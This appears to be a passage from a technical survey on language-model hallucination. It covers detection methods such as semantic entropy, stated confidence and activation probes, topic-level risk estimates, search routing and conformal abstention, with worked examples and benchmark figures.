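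Training models on open rubrics has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. The model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold. The varied targets may have made the training signal too noisy, or a single model may lack the capacity to learn the best behaviour for every penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews a separate experiment in which one model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them, while models trained for one penalty each did well when that penalty was high. If the capacity explanation is right, it is unrealistic to expect one model to do best under every rubric, at least for models of the size tested.

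### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing incentives can't solve the problem, because hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer always has to produce a next token, and it learns which words go together without any access to the world they describe. In their view, it therefore has no internal sign that a fact is missing, and "I don't know" is just another phrase it has learned to produce in certain contexts. They conclude that rewarding the phrase can't make the model use it at the right times.

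Their evidence is a system called a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answers against a structured database and makes the model abstain when an answer can't be confirmed. On questions about US rivers and about philosophers, it let no false answers through. This shows that an outside check can stop hallucinations when the database covers the subject, but not that it is the only way to stop them, which their argument requires.

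Several results suggest that models have some internal sign of a missing fact. Activation probes can often distinguish correct answers from false ones, and models score better when someone else withholds the answers whose stated confidence falls below a threshold. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had abstained at random, it would have had to know nearly twice as much as o4-mini to get this result. More likely, it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

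Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case that abstention is a learned behaviour that need not match what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, abstained on most of Li's tier 5 questions, although its predecessor had answered most of them correctly. They also disagree less with Kalai and colleagues about pretraining than they suggest, since the bound on base models already implies that learning to imitate text leads to false statements. Their disagreement is about whether post-training can correct this.

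*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical proof that hallucination is inevitable. The proof numbers every possible model and every possible question, then defines the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The paper adds that no program can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so any model that always answers yes or no to such questions must be wrong infinitely often.

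These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but not that a model must state falsehoods, because neither proof treats abstention as an acceptable response. The first counts any response that differs from the defined answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", and the second allows only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues don't reject the incentive account, since they list scoring that rewards confident guesses as one cause of hallucination.

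Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. They add that a model need not be very capable to do this. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right.

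## How to tell that a model does not know the answer

The wording of a single fluent answer rarely shows whether a model recalled the fact or guessed. To tell the difference, researchers repeat the question and compare the answers, ask the model how confident it is, or examine its activations. Each method gives the answer a score, and if the score is too low, a program can withhold the answer, run a search or pass the question to a person.

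### Ranking, calibration and selective answering

A useful score ranks correct answers above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

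Adding 0.09 to all five scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order. Calibration depends on the values themselves. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error groups answers with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the groups. A developer needs only good ranking to have a model abstain on the least certain 30% of questions, but also needs calibration if an open rubric makes answering worthwhile above 75% confidence.

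In selective answering, a model answers only the questions with the highest scores. A curve of its error rate against the share of questions it answers shows how much a detector helps. Take a model that would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If the scores of correct and false answers each follow a bell curve of the same width, the error rates among the questions it answers are:

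| Share answered | AUROC 0.7 | AUROC 0.8 | AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 22% | 17% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% | 12% | 5% |

With an AUROC of 0.8, abstaining on 30 questions prevents 18 of the 30 false answers but also withholds 12 correct ones.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer differently when asked the same question again. The same answer should recur if the model's parameters make it much more likely than the others, while answers should vary if the parameters contain no information on the subject. The safeguard in Kalai's case study compares two answers, and sampling more allows a finer measure of how much they vary.

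Different wordings of the same answer complicate the comparison. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so a measure based on strings would count them as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. The model answers the question M times, with its randomness turned up.
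2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, given the question. Each answer joins a cluster with the same meaning or starts a new one.
3. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ),

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of cluster i. When a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of the M answers in each cluster can replace P(Cᵢ), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

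They give the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose it gave these ten answers:

| Meaning | Answers | P | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. If the four wrong answers had all differed from one another, the entropy would rise to 1.23, although the most common answer would still have a 60% share.

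Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so it is 0.90 here whether the model finally replies with G12C or G12D. The share of samples that agree with the reply is 60% for G12C and 30% for G12D, so it does distinguish the two answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models answered trivia, general knowledge, biomedical and simple mathematics questions, as well as questions from web searches, all without supporting text. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. The AUROC of semantic entropy varied little between model families and sizes.

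Some errors came from the clustering. A model that was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The algorithm treated these answers as having different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

The method also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then asked GPT-4 those questions afresh. Disagreement among the new answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

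### Asking the model how sure it is

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) defined two kinds of self-assessment. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the estimated chance that the model will answer a question correctly, and it usually comes from a classifier added on top of the model. Its target value for each question is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, which is 0.6 in the sotorasib example.

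Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with versions of P(True) and P(IK). For P(True), the model judged its main answer after seeing its other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, which gave an AUROC of 0.70. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better in today's models. In place of P(IK), they trained a simple classifier on the model's final activations. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions.

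The easiest way to have a model assess itself is to ask for its confidence level. This number may reflect a style learned in post-training more than the likelihood of being right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared four ways of getting a confidence level, along with 20 other methods that use only a model's text.

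They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, all released in 2025, and had every model reason in writing before answering. The free-answer questions came from TriviaQA, from HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and from CoQA, which asks about a text in the course of a conversation. Each combination of model and test used 500 questions. These are the averages, with calibration error in percentage points:

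| How the model gives its confidence | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five answers | Calibration error, one answer | Calibration error, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number after its answer | 0.72 | 0.81 | 23 | 12 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a number | 0.75 | 0.82 | 21 | 12 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 14 | 9 |
| Hedging phrases, which a fixed list converts to numbers | 0.70 | 0.79 | 25 | 15 |

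Asking for several candidates worked best, possibly because it makes the model compare alternatives. The five-answer versions average the stated confidence of answers with the same meaning, and this helped in every row. Semantic entropy with five samples had an average AUROC of 0.76. A single reply that lists several candidates did about as well with much less computation.

A model's confidence can help rank its answers even when it is badly calibrated. Qwen3-4B answered 26% of HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 64 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 91%. Its AUROC was still 0.73, so its confidence helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaging answers can make a well-calibrated model underconfident. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of CoQA questions correctly with a calibration error of 1 point, but averaging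 five answers lowered its confidence too far and raised the error to 11 points.

### How the methods compare on stronger models

TriviaQA is the closest of these tests to ordinary closed-book questions. The table gives AUROC for the candidate-list method and for semantic entropy:

| Model | Accuracy | Candidate list, one answer | Candidate list, five answers | Semantic entropy, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
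| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy did much better than a single stated confidence for the two weaker models and much worse for the two stronger ones. This may be because a stronger model's remaining errors are more consistent, so comparing repeated answers catches fewer of them. Wang and Zhang suggest another reason for GPT-5-mini, that it varies its wording more, which can cause errors in methods that compare answers. The figures for the stronger models are also imprecise, because each gave only about 60 false answers. On HotpotQA, however, semantic entropy worked slightly better for DeepSeek-V3.2 than for either Qwen model.

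No method did best on every test. Averaged candidate lists were best overall on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, SteerConf gave the best ranking, with the highest overall AUROC. It repeats the question with instructions to be more cautious or more confident and checks whether the answer and the confidence stay the same. However, it made GPT-5-mini underconfident, because that model reacted too strongly to the most cautious instruction.

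Evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reviews one study in which reasoning improved average calibration and another in which reasoning models were often overconfident, sometimes more so after longer reasoning. A third found that a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal its uncertainty unless researchers also sample several answers. *Reasoning's Razor* itself found that reasoning made detectors more accurate overall but could make them miss more cases when the limit on false alarms was very strict. Such a strict limit matters to developers whose users would not tolerate many needless abstentions.

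Gekhman and colleagues found that factual errors in a model's thinking made a false final answer more likely, so checking for these errors could also help identify false answers.

### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

A model's activations change as soon as it reads the name of a person or thing. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used them to predict how well a model would answer questions about that entity. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, then averaged the activations at the end of the name across three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. Their activation probe, KEEN, turns the resulting list of numbers z into a prediction:

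f(z) = σ(θ · z),

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ is again the logistic function.

KEEN was trained and tested on separate sets of entities, drawn from 3,472 in PopQA with about five questions each. Across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Vicuna families, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. KEEN therefore explained between a third and a half of the variation in accuracy between entities, and page views at most a tenth. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because each entity had only about five questions.

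The probe seems to measure something more general than success on one set of questions. Gottesman and Geva trained probes on short questions and applied them to biographies, where the probes' scores still had a correlation of about 0.6 with the share of true claims. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities raised those entities' scores and tended to lower the scores of others, which fits earlier evidence that new facts can overwrite old ones.

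But KEEN gives only one score per entity. Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the most accurate score KEEN could give him is 0.67, and that score doesn't identify the wrong answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known entities, for which the model got at least two details right, and unknown ones, for which it got every detail wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the second to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

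These features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions, and removing it sharply reduced refusals. The model normally declined to answer when asked about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up details when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. The effects were weaker in larger models. The autoencoders were trained only on the base models, so post-training apparently used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

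Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones when the model doesn't refuse. The best one in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

### Claude's default refusal and how it fails

Anthropic's researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by mapping which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They describe declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, unless features for familiar names and topics suppress it.

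When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features linked to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress Claude's default refusal, and Claude answers basketball. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so Claude refuses to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

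The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested. Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because Claude recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

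Familiarity is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model has stored a particular fact. Li's results also support this, since models had often stored a famous entity's name but not its founding year.

The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and they had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects. The evidence also comes from a few worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism fails.

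### Cost and access

Users of most commercial models can see only the text, which rules out the methods that read activations. Developers can use all of them.

| Method | Answers generated per question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1, or 5 for an average | The model's text |
| Semantic entropy by counting | 5 to 10 | The model's text and a second model to compare answers |
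| P(True), as Farquhar and colleagues ran it | About 10, plus a judgment | Token probabilities and a few solved examples |
| KEEN | None | Activations and graded questions for training |
| Familiarity features | None | Activations and a sparse autoencoder |

*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the computation needed to generate repeated answers as the main drawback of semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer, but unlike the original method, the probe cannot work from text alone.

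Another approach predicts whether a model knows a new fact without running the model on it. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) tested what a model knew on a training set of facts, then used a separate embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to predict which other facts the model would know. The method worked across four language models and three sets of facts.

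### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had given the correct answer every time. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the study: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Such errors limit how well any measure of agreement can distinguish false answers from correct ones. Suppose a third of a model's false answers are as consistent as its correct ones. Agreement can distinguish that third from correct answers no better than chance, so even if it distinguished the rest perfectly, the AUROC would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

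*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. All four detection methods it tested detected these errors poorly, including methods that don't rely on agreement between answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026) combined agreement between answers with the model's token probabilities, and still found consistent, confident hallucinations hard to identify.

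The signals inside a model can fail for a similar reason. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text. It uses the same association to say, correctly, that he studied there.

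To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual statements. For each false answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, like Chicago for Obama. Otherwise they called it unassociated, as when a model names a random city for a person it knows nothing about. They then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama:

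| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's false answers overall, but about 29% of its false answers on the most popular subjects. Users ask about popular subjects more often, so these errors may make up more than 16% of the false answers they get.

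Fine-tuning Llama to refuse had similar limits. After training on unassociated errors and correct answers, the model refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on questions that had produced associated errors to only 33%.

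These results are partly explained by how Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors, which selected for errors that resembled correct answers in one respect. But the same resemblance appeared in tests of other parts of the network, so it is less likely that the definition created it. The study covered two small models without thinking and did not test stated confidence.

Its results are also consistent with the presence of some information about truth, since 0.69 is better than chance. In *Inside-Out*, probes often ranked a correct answer above the false one a model preferred. Those probes used both the question and a proposed answer, which may provide more information than the question alone.

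Using a second model is a promising way to check an answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection with a probe that also draws on another model. Wang and Zhang describe earlier work in which comparing answers with a second model helped even when that model was weaker. Li found that two models from different companies rarely gave the same wrong answer to hard questions, which may explain why the check works. It would fail if both models had learned the same common misconception from their training text.

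### False answers to questions the model can answer

In the sotorasib example, the model gives the correct answer six times out of ten and a false answer the other four. Calderon and colleagues' threshold would count that question as passed. A method that estimates whether the model knows about sotorasib would probably give a fairly high score and fail to flag the false answers.

Semantic entropy flags the question, but abstaining would withhold an answer the model usually gets right. A better response is to generate several answers and return the most common one. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which this improved results on reasoning and common-sense questions. Here, this method would usually select G12C. If the model gave G12D six times and G12C three times, the method would usually select G12D, which is false,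 and the disagreement among the answers would be the only warning.

Repeating a question can't reveal errors that depend on its wording, because a model may give the same false answer each time. Some methods that Wang and Zhang tested therefore ask the question in several wordings. One of them, SPUQ, had an average AUROC of 0.78, slightly above semantic entropy's.

### Detectors that learn the topic instead of the truth

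Suppose a developer trains a probe on questions about US presidents, which the model mostly answers correctly, and questions about minor footballers, which it mostly gets wrong. The probe can score well just by distinguishing the two topics. It will then label a false answer about a president as correct, and it may be useless for questions about chemistry.

Cheang and colleagues found that one such shortcut, using page views alone, separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. A high AUROC on a mixture of popular and obscure subjects is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects whether individual answers are true.

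Detectors often perform much worse on questions from outside their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested simple probes and more elaborate detectors that use activations. Both were close to random on new datasets, even when the questions had a similar format, and the elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over the simple ones. KEEN transferred better, from short questions to biographies, but in both tests it predicted how much a model knew about an entity, not whether a particular answer was true.

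Methods that need no training can't learn this shortcut, which is a strong reason to prefer agreement or stated confidence for unfamiliar questions. Developers can guard against it in a trained probe by holding out whole topics during training and testing on those. They can also compare correct and false answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* did, which keeps the topic the same.

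## Estimating hallucination risk by topic before a model is used

A detector scores one question at a time, after a user has asked it. Before releasing a product, a developer needs to know how often the model will state something false on the kinds of questions its users are likely to ask. The developer can calculate this from the model's accuracy and hallucination rate if both are measured for each topic.

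### The risk formula

If a model has accuracy A and hallucination rate H on a topic, the chance that it answers a question on that topic falsely is

r = (1 − A) × H.

The formula is exact under Jackson and colleagues' definitions, because H covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In their November 2025 results, Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, which gives a risk of 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which gives a risk of 22%. Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as Grok 4 but gave far fewer false answers.

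The overall risk is the average of the topic risks, weighted by how often users ask about each topic. Suppose that 80% of the questions to a company's assistant are about common subjects and 20% are about rare ones. The shares, accuracies and hallucination rates for the two groups are assumptions, and the other figures follow from them:

| Questions | Share | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Risk of a false answer | False share of answers given |
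|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Rare | 20% | 40% | 70% | 42% | 51% |
| All | 100% | 84% | 62.5% | 10% | 11% |

The 10% average is a poor guide to the risk for either rare or common questions. Rare questions are 21 times as likely as common ones to get a false answer, and they account for 84% of all false answers. When the assistant answers a rare question, the answer is slightly more likely to be false than true. The average also depends on what people ask. If the share of rare questions doubled to 40%, the overall risk would rise to 18% with no change in the model.

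Benchmark averages hide differences between topics. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, models did worst on Africa and Asia, but 78% of the data concerns North America, so the overall score mostly reflects performance there. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

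Measuring risk by topic takes many questions. The 600 public AA-Omniscience questions cover 42 topics, or about 14 each, so an accuracy of 50% on one topic would have a margin of error of about 26 points. To estimate a topic's risk of 42% to within 5 points, a developer needs about 375 questions on that topic.

### What predicts accuracy in advance

Few developers can write hundreds of questions for every topic, so most need another way to estimate which topics are risky. The easiest measure to obtain is a subject's popularity, counted in page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports a correlation of about 0.4 between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the correlation was only about 0.1. Li's correlation of 0.77 is higher partly because it predicts how many of 140 models know a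 fact, which averages out the chance involved in any one answer. Page views are therefore more useful for sorting groups of questions than for predicting single answers.

Accuracy also depends on the type of fact. Mallen and colleagues found that models were more accurate on questions about countries and sports, whose answers are easier to guess, than on questions about occupations, authors and directors. For larger models, accuracy on the harder questions also depended more on the subject's popularity.

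Topic frequency helps estimate hallucination risk for most models. Smith and colleagues found a positive rank correlation between the number of works on a topic and the quality of a model's references in 37 of 38 models, with a median of 0.55. But the correlation for DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 0.02, so the gap between its scores on climate change and rural school dropout doesn't reflect a trend across all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues think the model was near its ceiling on nearly all of them. If so, developers testing the largest models will need rarer topics to find what those models don't know.

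The date of an event also helps predict hallucination risk. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about events from 2015 to April 2025. Accuracy was fairly steady for events up to 2022 and then fell for later ones, because the models' training data ended during that later period. Most models also declined to answer more of the recent questions, so the risk of a false answer rose less than accuracy fell.

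### Regions and languages

TiEBe covers 22 countries, and accuracy was at least 20 points lower for 12 of them than for the United States. The largest gap, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was 41 points. On events before 2023, nine countries had gaps of at least 20 points. Average accuracy on these earlier events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's GDP, but only 0.15 with its population. The figures for individual countries can be imprecise because some are based on few questions. For example, only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo concern events before 2023.

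Region doesn't always predict accuracy in this way. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the open model Velvet-14B answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe, and Apertus-8B scored 68% and 59%. The European questions may have been about more obscure facts. A developer can therefore use region to help decide which topics to test, but should still test them before estimating the model's accuracy.

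The language of a question can affect accuracy separately from its subject. Almeida and colleagues translated their questions into the main languages of 16 countries. For ten countries, average accuracy changed by less than 3 points, but it fell sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy overall, largely because it declined to answer more questions, which lowers accuracy without adding false answers.

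Other studies measured hallucination directly. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found higher rates in the languages with less training text. The smallest model hallucinated in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. The trained classifiers used to find the errors may also be less reliable in such languages. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers were free of hallucination in English but only 24% in low-resource languages, even with larger models and more training data. Answers had to be complete as well as accurate to count, so some of the other 76% may have been incomplete rather than false.

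### Why the hallucination rate needs its own test

Most of these predictors forecast accuracy, but risk also depends on how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which can vary by topic. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure real ones.

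Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work, unlike an invented one, leaves enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can suppress Claude's default refusal. So a developer who measures abstention with made-up names will probably underestimate the risk of hallucination on real but rare subjects.

### Sending rare questions to search

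The forecast can help decide which questions need a search. Suppose also that, in the 80/20 example, search reduces the risk on rare questions from 42% to 15%. Searching only for those questions, which are a fifth of the traffic, would cut the overall risk from 10% to 4.6%.

Mallen and colleagues tested this kind of routing in 2022, when search could also do considerable harm. They gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search for each PopQA question and compared the results with its unaided answers:

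| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without search | 17% | 49% |

Always searching gave 41% accuracy, and never searching gave 34%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have reached 51%. Search did harm in 10% of cases, and in those the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 88% in the cases where search helped.

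The rule was to search when the subject of a question had fewer page views than a threshold. The threshold was set separately for each type of fact, using a development set to find the number of page views below which searching gave better results. The best version combined search with GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own background passage. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Routing also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Small models gained little because they needed search for almost every question.

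Assistants with search tools now often decide when to use them. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model with a poor sense of what it knows may search needlessly or fail to search when it should. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but seldom guess, may be well suited to working with search tools. A developer with access to activations could also use a probe like KEEN, instead of page views, to route questions.

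### Abstaining to meet an error target

Where search is unavailable, the forecast can help set a threshold for abstaining. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. In the example, the model is right on 49% of the rare questions it attempts, so declining them all would be slightly better, unless a detector can pick out the answers that are more likely to be correct. Answering common questions is worthwhile until a false answer does about 47 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

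Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate has a mathematical guarantee. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the developer collects n questions with known answers. The model answers each one several times, and the score is the number of other answers that match the chosen one. The developer then picks the lowest threshold for which

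(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where F is the number of false answers the model still gives at that threshold and α is the target. Adding 1 to F treats the next question as if the model were going to answer it falsely. With 999 questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 false answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can meet a 5% target.

The guarantee is that, on average, a new question gets a false answer with probability at most α. This probability is the same quantity as r, the share of all questions, including unanswered ones, that get a false answer. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This holds, for example, when all of them are random draws from the same stream of users. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) presents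 a newer method that relies on the same assumption.

The method's guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor. If a model repeats the same false answers every time, the threshold rises until the model declines many questions it could have answered correctly.

A guarantee on average risk can hide a high risk on rare questions. In the 80/20 example, a 5% average limit still allows a risk of 0.5% on common questions and 23% on rare ones. Calibrating separately on each group would give each its own guarantee, but the developer would need enough rare questions with reliable answers.

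Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied a stricter guarantee, which limits the error rate among the answers a model actually gives. If the model would get a share μ of questions wrong by answering them all, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. The formula describes the best case, in which the model abstains only on questions it would get wrong. For a 10% limit and a model that would get 60 of 100 rare questions wrong, the minimum is about 56 abstentions. That leaves 44 answers, about 4 of them false. Real detectors also withhold correct answers, so the true number would be higher. For the small open models Kotte tested, the minimum averaged 38% on TriviaQA and 78% on Natural Questions.

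The guarantee on the error rate can fail when the type of question changes. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, such as TriviaQA and then Natural Questions, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did no better. A monitor that abstained whenever it couldn't certify the error rate met the target in all 16 cases, but it required feedback on the correct answers even for questions the model had declined, which few products get.

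### Hallucination with search enabled

Models with search answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly, so Fan and colleagues built a harder benchmark, HalluHard. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions to each.

Outside programming, the model must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge opens the source to check it. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. These are the percentages of hallucinated claims, or of responses with at least one hallucination in programming, for two models from late 2025:

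| Domain | GPT-5.2 with thinking | The same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming. The rates can't be used as r in the risk formula, since a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, but they show that errors remain common when a model can look things up.

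Search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 74% to 52%, which is still more than half. Many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

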